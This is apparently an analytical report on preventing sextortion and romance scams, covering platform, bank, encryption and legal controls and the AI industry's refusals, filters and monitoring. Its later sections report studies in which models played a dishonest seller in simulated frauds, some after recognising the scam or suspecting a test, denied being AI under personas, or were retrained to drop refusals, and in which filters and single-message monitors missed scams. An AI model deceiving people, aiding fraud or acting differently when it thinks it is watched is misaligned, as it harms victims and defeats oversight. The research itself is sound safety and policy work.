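Once the offender makes the demand, the victim needs a quick way to report him. The Canadian centre found that victims often couldn't describe extortion in a platform's reporting menu, and that many saw no meaningful action after they reported it. Snapchat has since added an option for financial sextortion. Staff at Cybertip.ca, the centre's tipline, often contact companies such as Instagram and Snapchat directly to get an offender's account disabled while the extortion is happening.

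Closing the offender's account interrupts the threats and may cut him off from other victims, but it doesn't delete the image, and he may have other accounts. The main drawback is the harm to users who are reported maliciously. A platform could limit that harm by freezing an account for a few hours while staff look at the messages, and by keeping the evidence for the police.

Platforms can also search for well-known blackmail scripts. WeProtect Global Alliance cites research that found the most popular scripts had been public since 2021, yet TikTok, Instagram and YouTube hadn't blocked them. Searching for exact wording is less useful now that a language model can reword every threat. A platform can use its own model to recognise a threat by its meaning, but only where it has access to the messages.

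### Delaying payments

A payment company can hold the first transfer to a new recipient for a day and let the sender cancel it. This gives a frightened victim time to talk to someone, and AI doesn't help the offender move the money sooner. The hold also delays urgent, legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat. An offender may respond by asking for a gift card instead, or by sending the image to one of the victim's friends to frighten the victim further.

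Payment delays probably help romance scam victims less, because they trust the scammer and may still confirm the payment the next day. Scammers can also tell victims what to say to the bank, and could use a language model to write detailed answers. A bank could let customers name a relative it may call about an unusual payment, though some people would see that as a loss of independence.

Sextortion payments are often too small to trigger ordinary fraud alerts. According to WeProtect Global Alliance, 36% of victims whose payments were known paid $100 or less, and another 40% paid between $100 and $500. A shop that questioned only gift card purchases above $500 would therefore miss most of these payments. The organisation reports that experts advise banks to examine a $100 transaction in a child's account as carefully as a $10,000 one in an adult's.

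Bank software that flags possible sextortion payments could produce many false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments from children's accounts, 20 of which go to extorters. If its software catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 60 for every real case it catches. Freezing all the flagged payments would annoy many families, while a short message explaining sextortion and how to get help would take each of them a few seconds to read.

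Banks can also look for extorters' accounts, which tend to receive small, irregular payments, sometimes from victims who live near each other because the offender targeted one school. AI could make this pattern harder to find if it helps offenders open more accounts and collect fewer payments through each. PayPal told AP that it invests heavily in disrupting suspicious activity, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Reporters had identified three mule accounts that PayPal said it deleted shortly after they were created, but this doesn't show how many others it missed.

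Blocking a child's payment may not end the crime. When a child can't pay, some offenders ask them to hand over their social media accounts or pass on money from other victims. A bank that stops a suspicious payment should therefore also tell the child where to get help.

### What the controls would do to an offender's income

In the invented example, the offender threatens 20 people and six pay him. The table shows the effect of a control that halves the number of people who reach one step, first without AI and then with AI that cuts chat time by 80%.

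| Control halves the share of people who | Income per hour without AI | Income per hour with AI | People threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $13.8 | $25.7 | 20 |
| Reply to the first message | $11.6 | $18.9 | 10 |
| Send an image after chatting | $7.8 | $16.4 | 10 |
| Pay after a threat | $6.9 | $12.9 | 20 |

Of these changes, only halving the share who pay leaves the offender with AI worse off than he was without it, because he has already done the work by the time they decide whether to pay. To cancel out this use of AI exactly, a control would have to cut the share who pay by about 46%, from 30% to 16%.

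This assumes that people who refuse take as much of his time as people who pay, that the average payment stays the same, and that AI changes only chat time. The last assumption matters most. If AI also sent all the first messages, he would earn $40 an hour, and halving the share who pay would leave him with $20. Payment controls would then have to stop about 65% of payments to bring him back to his original income.

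Payment controls still leave 20 people facing threats, while warnings about nude images cut that number to 10. Since the threats themselves can lead to suicide, a control on images could prevent more harm even though it reduces the offender's income less. He might also respond to the lost income by working longer and threatening more people, until he decides the crime is no longer worth his time.

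### TikTok's image messages

TikTok expanded its direct messages in 2025 to let users send each other images. AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) argues that some recent changes by technology companies have made young people more vulnerable, and TikTok is one of its main examples. According to Cybertip.ca figures in Cengiz's summary of the AP investigation, *Sosyal medya devleri istismarcılara kalkan oldu* (2026), victims named TikTok in 2% of sextortion reports in 2023, 27% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, when it was the most frequently named platform.

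Before the change, offenders contacted most victims on other platforms. The Pointer's *Educating parents and youth about online sextortion* (2025) describes more than 2,600 Canadian reports from September 2023 to August 2024, in which offenders reached most victims through Instagram or Snapchat.

Most of the increase in TikTok's share seems to come from more reports about TikTok, rather than fewer about other platforms. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Research* gives totals of 4,762 sextortion reports and requests for help in 2023, 2,507 in 2024 and 2,827 in 2025. If the TikTok percentages apply to these totals, reports naming TikTok rose from about 95 in 2023 to 763 in 2025, while all others fell from 4,667 to 2,064. Had TikTok reports stayed at 95, the fall in other reports would have raised TikTok's share to only about 4%.

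User growth is also an unlikely explanation, because TikTok was already very popular in 2023 and would have needed about eight times as many users. Offenders may have become more familiar with TikTok, though. AP found many accounts there offering methods, tools and scripts for extortion. Other platforms were becoming more common in related crimes too. Jacques Marcoux, the Canadian centre's research director, names Telegram along with TikTok in CTV News' *Online child luring cases up 20 per cent prompting calls for legislation*. Telegram had allowed images for years.

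It is less clear whether TikTok's change led to more victims overall or moved the crime from other platforms. If TikTok's share in 2024 was still 2%, reports naming it rose by about 710 in 2025, while other reports fell by about 390. So more than half of the rise on TikTok could have come from offenders who would otherwise have used another service.

Reports about Canadian children rose faster than the total, by 47%, from 1,249 in 2024 to 1,837 in 2025. NCMEC's American count of financial sextortion rose by nearly 40% in the same year, so a general increase could explain much of the Canadian rise. But TikTok may have affected the American figures too, and the two counts often move differently. In 2024, the Canadian total fell by 47% while the American count rose by about 35%.

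The increase most likely happened because image messages made TikTok more attractive to extorters, but the effect on the total number of victims is uncertain. This estimate has some error because one report can name several platforms and the Canadian totals include other requests for help. Monthly counts would show whether the increase began just after the change. TikTok doesn't allow direct messages for users under 16, so researchers could also compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, although some children lie about their age.

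TikTok told AP that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, but this reminder is unlikely to protect someone who already trusts the offender. The company also argued that criminals find the platform less attractive because its messages don't have end-to-end encryption, though the rise in reports suggests that this wasn't enough to keep them away.

### Default encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't scan it for abuse. Meta finished making this the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024. That year, reports to NCMEC fell by 19%, which NCMEC attributed partly to wider use of encryption.

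Reports to NCMEC fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies had begun to combine many tips about the same image into one report. The 19% figure compares the 29.2 million separate incidents NCMEC counted in 2024 with the reports it received in 2023. This smaller fall could still reflect other changes in how companies detect or report abuse.

The total number of reports is also a poor measure of sextortion. Most reports concern sexual images of children in general, and companies find many of these by matching them to known images, which doesn't work for a picture that a teenager took a few minutes ago. NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024, up from about 27,000 in 2023, even though total reports fell. The number might have risen further without encryption, but the new American reporting law also took effect that year,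 so the effects of encryption and the law are hard to separate.

Coffren (2025), who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children, testified to the US Senate that its systems flagged more than 1,400 reports a day in which a child seemed to be in imminent danger. She told AP that offenders quickly try to move children to places where nobody will detect the conversation.

*Instagram and WhatsApp lead in sextortion reports, iMessage is weaponized against teenagers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Instagram and WhatsApp came first in complaints to Australia's online safety regulator, while offenders also targeted teenagers through iMessage and Snapchat. WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption by default. Telegram, another common service for threats against children, uses it only in optional "secret chats", so it could detect much more than a company that can't read its users' messages.

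Researchers could estimate the effect of encryption by comparing Messenger each month with a service whose encryption didn't change, and counting victims' reports separately from automatic detections. If encryption hid cases without changing how often the crime happened, automatic detections on Messenger should have fallen while victims' reports stayed about the same. If it also attracted offenders, victims' reports should have risen.

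The privacy case for encryption is strong. Encryption protects conversations from company employees, hackers and governments that demand access. It also protects intimate pictures that couples share willingly, which could otherwise be used for sextortion. Privacy advocates also argue that governments could force a company to use its scanning system to look for political material. People with dangerous secrets, such as journalists' sources, can't rely on a company's promise to scan only for abuse.

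Meta said it knew of the concerns about child safety and had waited to encrypt Messenger until it had developed safety features that work with encryption. Limits on contact from strangers and checks that run on the phone can both work with encryption. So can user reports, because a victim's phone can send the messages to the company when he reports them. But encryption removes a chance to help children who never report, and this is a serious loss because most victims of sextortion don't report it.

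### Removing images

If an offender publishes an image, the victim can ask platforms to remove it and block copies. NCMEC's Take It Down service does this for pictures of people under 18. Software on the victim's device turns the picture into a short code called a hash, which participating companies compare with the images people upload. The picture never leaves the device. Image matching generally recognises copies with small changes, but an offender could use AI to make a new picture with a different hash. Companies also can't check images this way on their servers when messages are end-to-end encrypted.

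The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if it was published without the subject's consent, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It covers adults and children, and both real images and realistic AI fakes. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the FTC enforces these requirements. The law also makes it a crime to publish such images or to threaten to do so for extortion.

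The 48-hour removal deadline is long for sextortion, because an offender can send the picture straight to the victim's friends, who may see it within minutes. The deadline is more useful for images that stay on public sites. Critics of the law, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, worry that platforms will remove lawful material because they don't have time to check each request.

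Victims had good reason to want a legal duty on platforms. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 13 victims of intimate image abuse and found that platforms' reporting processes were hostile, opaque and ineffective. The sample is small and covers many kinds of abuse. The study came out before the 48-hour rule took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show whether the rule helped.

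### Controls that work against faked images

An offender who fakes an image can skip the conversation and so avoid several of these controls. Cybertip.ca's *Online Harms* lists an October 2026 alert in which the tipline warned about the growing use of AI-made images in sextortion. It said that offenders often needed only a profile picture and that many of the young victims had paid.

| Step | Control | Effect when the offender fakes the image |
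|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Checks on new accounts | Still works, because he needs accounts to send threats |
| Target selection | Private accounts | Hides most photographs, but often not the profile picture |
| First contact | Limits on messages from strangers | Still works, and can keep the threat from reaching the victim |
| Move to a private channel | Warning about changing apps | Bypassed |
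| Trust-building | Notice that the other account was a scam | Bypassed |
| Lever | Warning or block on the victim's phone | Bypassed |
| Lever | Hidden friend list | Still works if he can't find the names elsewhere |
| Demand | Quick reporting and account closure | Still works |
| Payment | Delays and limits on gift cards | Still works |
| Aftermath | Removal and image matching | Works on copies, but he can make a new fake |

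Limits on messages from strangers may work even better against faked pictures than against ordinary sextortion. An offender who skips the chat has to send his threats to people who have never accepted a message from him. If the platform doesn't deliver pictures from strangers, he also couldn't send the picture that makes the threat frightening.

### Displacement and the spread of benefits

Research on other crimes suggests that offenders switch methods or targets less often than people expect. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the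 reduction in crime.

The benefits of a preventive measure can spread beyond where it applies, because offenders don't know exactly where that is or because they decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. Offenders also switch only to alternatives that suit them. West Germany began fining motorcyclists without helmets in 1980, which made thieves who rode off without one easier to notice. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds in six years, while car thefts rose only slightly.

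Displacement may be more common online, because changing apps is much easier than learning to steal cars. Offenders in the Scam Survivors reports replaced Skype and Western Union with newer services but kept almost the same persona and demand. TikTok's figures also suggest that offenders respond quickly when a platform becomes more convenient.

A small amount of displacement could matter a lot. In the invented example with AI, stopping three of the six payments cuts the offender's income to $12.90 an hour. If one of those three victims buys a gift card instead, the offender earns $17.10 an hour, more than he earned before he had AI. Payment controls therefore need to cover the easy substitutes as well as the most popular service.

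Companies can help protect users on other platforms by sharing what they find. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that Meta passes information about sextortion accounts to other companies through a programme called Lantern. An offender who loses accounts on several platforms at once has fewer places to go. To measure the overall effect of a control, researchers would have to count cases on the platform that introduced it and on all the likely alternatives.

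### Advice not to pay

The Canadian centre's analysis of forum posts supports the usual advice to stop contact and not pay. Among victims who had paid, 93% said the offender asked for more. The true figure may be lower, because victims whom the offender left alone after one payment had less reason to post. But it is reasonable to expect further demands, since a payment shows that the victim has money and is frightened enough to send it.

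Victims also want to know whether the offender will publish the image if they refuse. WeProtect Global Alliance states that 70% of victims who ignore demands do not have their images distributed. It cites *The Cyber Pandemic* (Rajanikanth, 2023), an undergraduate thesis from Mount Royal University. Rajanikanth reviewed existing literature and collected no new data, so the number must come from an earlier source, which WeProtect Global Alliance doesn't identify. Without knowing who the victims were or how long they were tracked, we can't treat 70% as an established rate.

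Even if the 70% figure were reliable, it wouldn't show that refusing is safer than paying. That would require a comparable figure for victims who paid, and the two groups would have to be similar in other ways. Some victims also never learn that an offender has shared their picture. If the figure is right, three in ten victims who refuse have their images distributed, so telling a victim that nothing will happen would be false reassurance.

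The better argument against paying is that the offender keeps the image and can demand money again. If he publishes it, he loses his leverage and gives the platform more evidence against him. He may still publish it out of spite or to frighten the victim into paying, so victims should know beforehand how to get images removed.

Warning children never to send nude pictures doesn't protect them against fakes, and it may make victims who did send a picture more ashamed to ask for help. Parents and schools can instead tell children in advance that they won't be in trouble, whether the picture is real or fake, and that they can wake someone up if a threat comes at night.

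## Refusals and monitoring by AI companies

AI companies can see what offenders ask a model to do, which platforms and banks can't. A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts, and close the ones that offenders use. Refusals are useful for only a few tasks, because most of a scammer's requests look harmless.

### When a refusal can help

A refusal is when an AI model declines a request because answering it could cause harm. Whether a refusal prevents any harm depends on whether the harm is visible in a single request, whether the offender needs the model, and how good his next-best tool is.

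The table applies these questions to typical requests at each step. The answers are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Step | Typical request | Is the harm visible? | Does he need a model? | Next-best tool | Likely effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Make a portrait or a biography | No | No | Stolen photographs and copied profiles | Very small |
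| Preparation | Forge a passport | Yes | No | Forgers, or another person's documents | Small |
| Target selection | Sort public profiles by wealth | Sometimes | No | Paid ads or bulk messages | Small |
| First contact | Translate a greeting | No | Rarely | Ordinary translation software | Very small |
| Move to a private channel | Suggest a reason to change apps | No | No | A copied excuse | Very small |
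| Trust-building | Write or translate kind messages | No | Only to run many chats with few workers | Another model, or more workers | Small |
| Lever | Undress a photo of a real person | Yes | Usually, if he fakes images | Image-faking websites | Large only if those sites are hard to use |
| Lever | Build an investment site | Sometimes | No | A cheap copy of an existing site | Small |
| Demand | Write a threat | Yes | No | Threats copied from other offenders | Small |
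| Payment | Apply for accounts in false names | Sometimes | Rarely | Money mules | Small |
| Aftermath | Pose as a lawyer who recovers lost money | Sometimes | Sometimes | Copied letters or a skilled colleague | Moderate |

The most visibly harmful tasks are rarely the ones where a model helps most. A threat is obviously criminal, but offenders can copy one for free. Months of affectionate chat take a lot of work, which a model can save, but each message looks kind. Faking an intimate image is the main exception, because the purpose is clear from the request and few offenders could make a convincing one by hand. The effect of refusing such a request depends mostly on how easily the offender can find a website that will make the image instead.

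A request to write a threat is useful evidence even if refusing it barely hinders the offender, because it gives the company a reason to review the account's other activity.

AI companies also have to avoid refusing people who need help. A victim who pastes a threat into a chatbot to translate it, or to ask what to do, sends nearly the same words as the offender. A crime novelist may also ask the chatbot to write a threat. A filter that blocks every message containing a threat could refuse a frightened teenager who urgently needs help.

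### Content filters and friendly messages

Many companies use content filters, separate programs that check what people write to a model and what it writes back. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers could add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective.

The researchers couldn't ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated tax scams, online-selling scams and ordinary chats for comparison. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

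| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-selling scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the flags in the romance-baiting dialogues was correct. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. It flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, which would be expected if it wrongly flagged about one message in 1,300, since each dialogue contained roughly 280 messages.

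OpenAI's and Google's filters failed to catch any kind of scam, but they look for abusive language, so this is little evidence of how well filters designed for fraud would work. Llama Guard's results are more informative. It flagged nearly all the tax scams, which used urgent, threatening language, but none of the romance-baiting.

It is hard to call that a malfunction, because the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, and a filter that flagged their individual messages would also flag many messages between real friends. The exact percentages matter less now, since the dialogues were synthetic and companies have replaced these tools, but a newer filter that checks one message at a time would have the same difficulty.

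### Tests of newer models

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether models give criminals useful advice. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) put a fixed series of 12 questions to 14 models. The questions covered romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives, from planning the crime to expanding it. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale that the researchers developed with police and policy experts.

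The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and 5.6% of the answers contained material that was ready to use or better. Giving an innocent reason for the questions raised the average score by 0.86 points. The reason made less difference for romance scams than for identity theft, probably because a question about gaining someone's trust can be legitimate whatever reason the person gives.

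These results are reassuring about advice, but experienced scammers need labour more than advice. The test also covered only text, compared the answers with experts' estimates of what a web search would find rather than with actual search results, and used models now more than a year old.

Squire's simulated furniture sales, described earlier, directly tested whether current models would do a scammer's work. The instructions never used the word "scam". Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations.

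These models refused or warned the buyer in 196 of the 1,200 conversations (16%), but the buyer kept the money in 463 (39%). In 188 of those 463, the model kept playing the seller but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Claude Opus 5.5 refused three times but made this concession in 88 conversations. Counting only refusals would make it look about the same as models that nearly always took the money.

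Recognising the scam didn't always prevent it either. The buyer still paid in 133 of the 472 conversations where the model's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam. The models' reasoning often covered whether the model was being honest, but not what the buyer could lose. In one case, the model reasoned that it did "intend to deliver" the furniture. Squire recommends that companies score a model by what happens to the other person's money, which would also show whether training had corrected this mistake.

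The results cover one small fraud, and the same model played both sides of each conversation. Where the reasoning was readable, about a tenth of conversations included reasoning that the situation might be a test. This was most common among models that didn't go along with the scam, so those models might behave somewhat worse with a real buyer.

### Judging whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that develop over a long chat, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that does this. After three messages, a model summarises the conversation and rates the danger. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the danger is high. Another model uses the summary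 and the latest messages to judge whether the conversation is turning into a scam. Keeping a summary takes much less computation than rereading hundreds of messages each time.

The system caught all 83 romance frauds in a collection of real conversations. It flagged half of them by about the sixth message, and the median conversation had 469 messages. In a second collection, with eight kinds of scam, it caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%). Checking each message only on its own would have missed 94 of the 126.

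But the harmless conversations were a poor test for romance scams. Most came from general collections of dialogue, their median length was eight messages, and the sources did not include genuine online courtships. By the sixth message, a scammer and a sincere person on a dating app may have written almost the same things. Testing whether the system can tell them apart would require early messages from real couples who met online.

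Other work suggests that models have trouble judging how far a scam has progressed. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma et al., 2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports and tested whether models could tell when the scammer was about to make his final move, such as asking for payment. General-purpose language models did substantially worse than smaller programs trained for the task. All these conversations were scams, so the result doesn't contradict the high detection rates. But it means a company might correctly suspect a scam without knowing how long it has to investigate.

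False alarms are a serious problem because scams are rare among the personal conversations people have with AI. Suppose a company monitors one million such conversations, and 1,000 are part of a scam. At the rates Adnan and colleagues measured, it would catch about 984 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag nearly 27,000 others. Closing the account behind every flagged conversation would hurt people who use a chatbot for companionship, write romantic fiction or translate messages to a partner abroad.

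The company could instead use each flag as a reason to look for other evidence. Someone who translates love letters to one partner for months is probably in a relationship. That explanation is unlikely if the letters go to 40 partners under several names, although the user might be a translator with many clients. Even this limited check intrudes on users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and savings, and may not expect an employee to read those conversations.

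Adnan and colleagues designed their system to protect the person receiving the messages, which avoids some of these problems. A false alarm briefly annoys the user but doesn't take away their account. It also doesn't matter whether the scammer types his own messages, uses ChatGPT or runs a model on his own computer. People could keep their chats private by running the system themselves, but the main model tested had 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. Running the system on a phone would require a much smaller model that works nearly as well.

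### Linking accounts and sharing signals

Offenders can also divide their work among accounts so that none looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) shows that a monitor that compares accounts can catch misuse invisible in any single conversation. Its tests involved AI agents rather than romance scams, but scam groups that share a persona or a playbook should leave similar traces across their accounts.

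Legitimate accounts can resemble each other too. A companionship app may send the model the same instructions for every user, and colleagues at a translation agency may work on similar letters. Comparing accounts also requires the company to store and search more of what people write. The company could intrude less by comparing only accounts it already suspects, but it would then miss groups in which no account looks suspicious.

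Once a company has found a group of offenders, it has to decide when to close their accounts. Closing them immediately stops that use of the model but warns the group. Waiting a few days might reveal more accounts and the platforms where the group finds victims, but some victims could lose money in the meantime. For sextortion, waiting is very hard to justify because the threat may come within an hour.

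An AI company and a messaging service often each hold part of the evidence. Sharing information, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did in the Poipet case, can help them find victims whom neither could identify alone. They can do this without exchanging whole conversations, since a profile name, a phone number or a cryptocurrency address may be enough.

Sharing reports between companies also spreads mistakes. If five companies close a person's accounts because one of them made an error, he may lose contact with his friends and not know whom to ask for a review. A company that receives a report from another should therefore check it before closing any account, unless someone is in immediate danger.

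### Making models admit that they are AI

The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require services to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but a scammer will simply leave out this disclosure. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the model itself should tell the truth when someone directly asks whether it is human.

Under a rule that distinguishes the model's identity from its role, a companion chatbot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to admit to being an AI if asked "Are you a human?" People who enjoy companionship or fiction could continue without constant reminders that they are talking to an AI. A few might dislike having a character break the illusion, but it would do so only if they asked.

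Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to keep up a human persona, then asked each model whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 replies.

In tests, newer models disclose that they are AI more often, but the rates vary widely. *RealityTest* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, used questions written or spoken by hundreds of people in 49 countries. When asked directly while playing a realistic role, 17 text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and six speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, and models disclosed less often in scam scenarios. Adding one sentence that told the model to hide its identity reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%, even among the models that had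 disclosed most often.

Assigning a model a role can be enough to stop it from disclosing that it is an AI, even without an instruction to lie. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, compared with 36% when given a professional persona. One persona was a financial adviser, similar to the invented experts in romance-baiting.

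Most people don't directly ask whether they are talking to an AI. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of the responses to an ambiguous situation were direct questions about identity. People in dating scenarios asked less often, probably because the question could offend a genuine match, and were more likely to propose something like a video call. If 31% of victims asked once and the model disclosed 27% of the time, about 8% would learn that they were talking to an AI. If the model always disclosed, the figure would rise only to 31%, unless more people learned to ask.

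Disclosure also does nothing when a worker copies messages from a chatbot, because he can delete the admission before sending the reply. Most compound insiders described this kind of copying. The disclosure rule would matter more for fully automated chats, such as those on the dating apps where Claude played most of the people.

*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies whose generative AI was on the European market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to its output. A dating app could use these marks to label AI-made portraits. Labelling is better than blocking, since many honest people use AI to improve a photograph. But the marks have to survive compression and format conversion, and a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real.

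### Switching to other tools

The main objection to all these measures is that offenders can instead use open-weight models, which work without the developer's monitoring and which people can retrain to stop refusing. Mai and colleagues tested two retrained models, and 22.5% of these models' answers contained ready-to-use material or better, four times the rate for all 14 models together. The most helpful was a small model from an older generation, so an offender doesn't need the latest technology to avoid refusals.

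A scammer may not need a retrained model for ordinary scam conversations. In Squire's tests, several unmodified open-weight models played the dishonest seller as instructed, and some cost less than half a cent for each simulated payment. Lack of skill or money would stop few scammers from switching to such a model.

Companies can still monitor some offenders who use open models. Squire used these models through hosting companies, which run them on their own computers and charge for access. Many scammers would probably do the same, because it is easier than buying and maintaining the hardware. A hosting company could look for the same signs of fraud as the developer of a closed model. An offender who ran the model on his own computer would escape this monitoring but would have to set up the system himself.

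Insiders at scam compounds used ChatGPT even though they could have used open-weight models, which suggests that convenience matters. But ChatGPT seldom had reason to refuse their translation requests, so this doesn't show that they would have given up if it had stopped helping.

Offenders can easily switch chatbots, but even if they all do, a refusal can have some effect if the replacement is worse. In the invented sextortion example from earlier, AI shortened each chat from 30 minutes to six and raised the offender's income from $13.80 to $25.70 an hour. If refusals pushed him to a weaker model that cut chats only to ten minutes, he would earn $22.50 an hour, losing about 27% of what he had gained from AI.

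If one offender in five also went back to working without AI, the average loss would rise to about 42% of the gain. These numbers are invented. The benefit of refusals shrinks as open-weight models improve, and there would be none at this step if the replacement were just as good and every offender switched to it.

Refusals can also make a model less useful to honest people. Refusing to translate affectionate messages would inconvenience many couples while barely affecting scammers, who could use ordinary translation software. Refusing to undress photographs of real people blocks almost no legitimate use, so it is worth doing even if many offenders find another tool.

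### Laws on image-faking tools

Refusals by large AI companies can't do much about faked intimate images while specialised websites for making them remain easy to use. The EU's AI Act has prohibited these services since 2 December 2026. According to Faisal, the law covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent.

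Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that the law allows image generators that someone could misuse to stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. Refusals are therefore partly a legal requirement in the EU. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can also go to court.

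The first evidence of the effect of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers is discouraging. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the biggest sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the first day (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Bot Mutiny tested ten sites with an AI-made picture of a woman (*EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026). Eight sites at least partly undressed her, and six fully undressed her for free. The only safeguard the researchers found was a checkbox for users to confirm they had consent.

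One day is too short to judge a law. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. A better test would be to repeat the audit every few months, include any sites that replaced the old ones, and measure how many people visited them.

American and British rules focus more on what happens to the image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has adopted a 48-hour limit for removing it, like the one in the American Take It Down Act, while the EU has no fixed deadline. Some American states go further. *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps* (Sunil, 2026) describes a law that prohibits the apps and lets victims sue their providers. A court rejected an attempt by the AI company xAI to block the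 law.

Authorities can also pressure the businesses that image-faking sites rely on. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop people from finding the tools. Shultz and colleagues also want legal duties for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, and EU rules that cover the misuse of open-weight models. Cutting off card payments wouldn't directly stop anyone from using a free site, but it could make the site unprofitable if the free images are meant to attract paying customers.

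The offenders' location also matters. If a site blocked only European visitors, it would become less convenient for a pupil in Vienna who wanted to humiliate a classmate, but an extorter in Nigeria or the Philippines could still use it to fake a picture of an Austrian boy. To hinder the extorter, authorities would have to get the site closed or persuade its host to drop it, and then do the same with its replacements.
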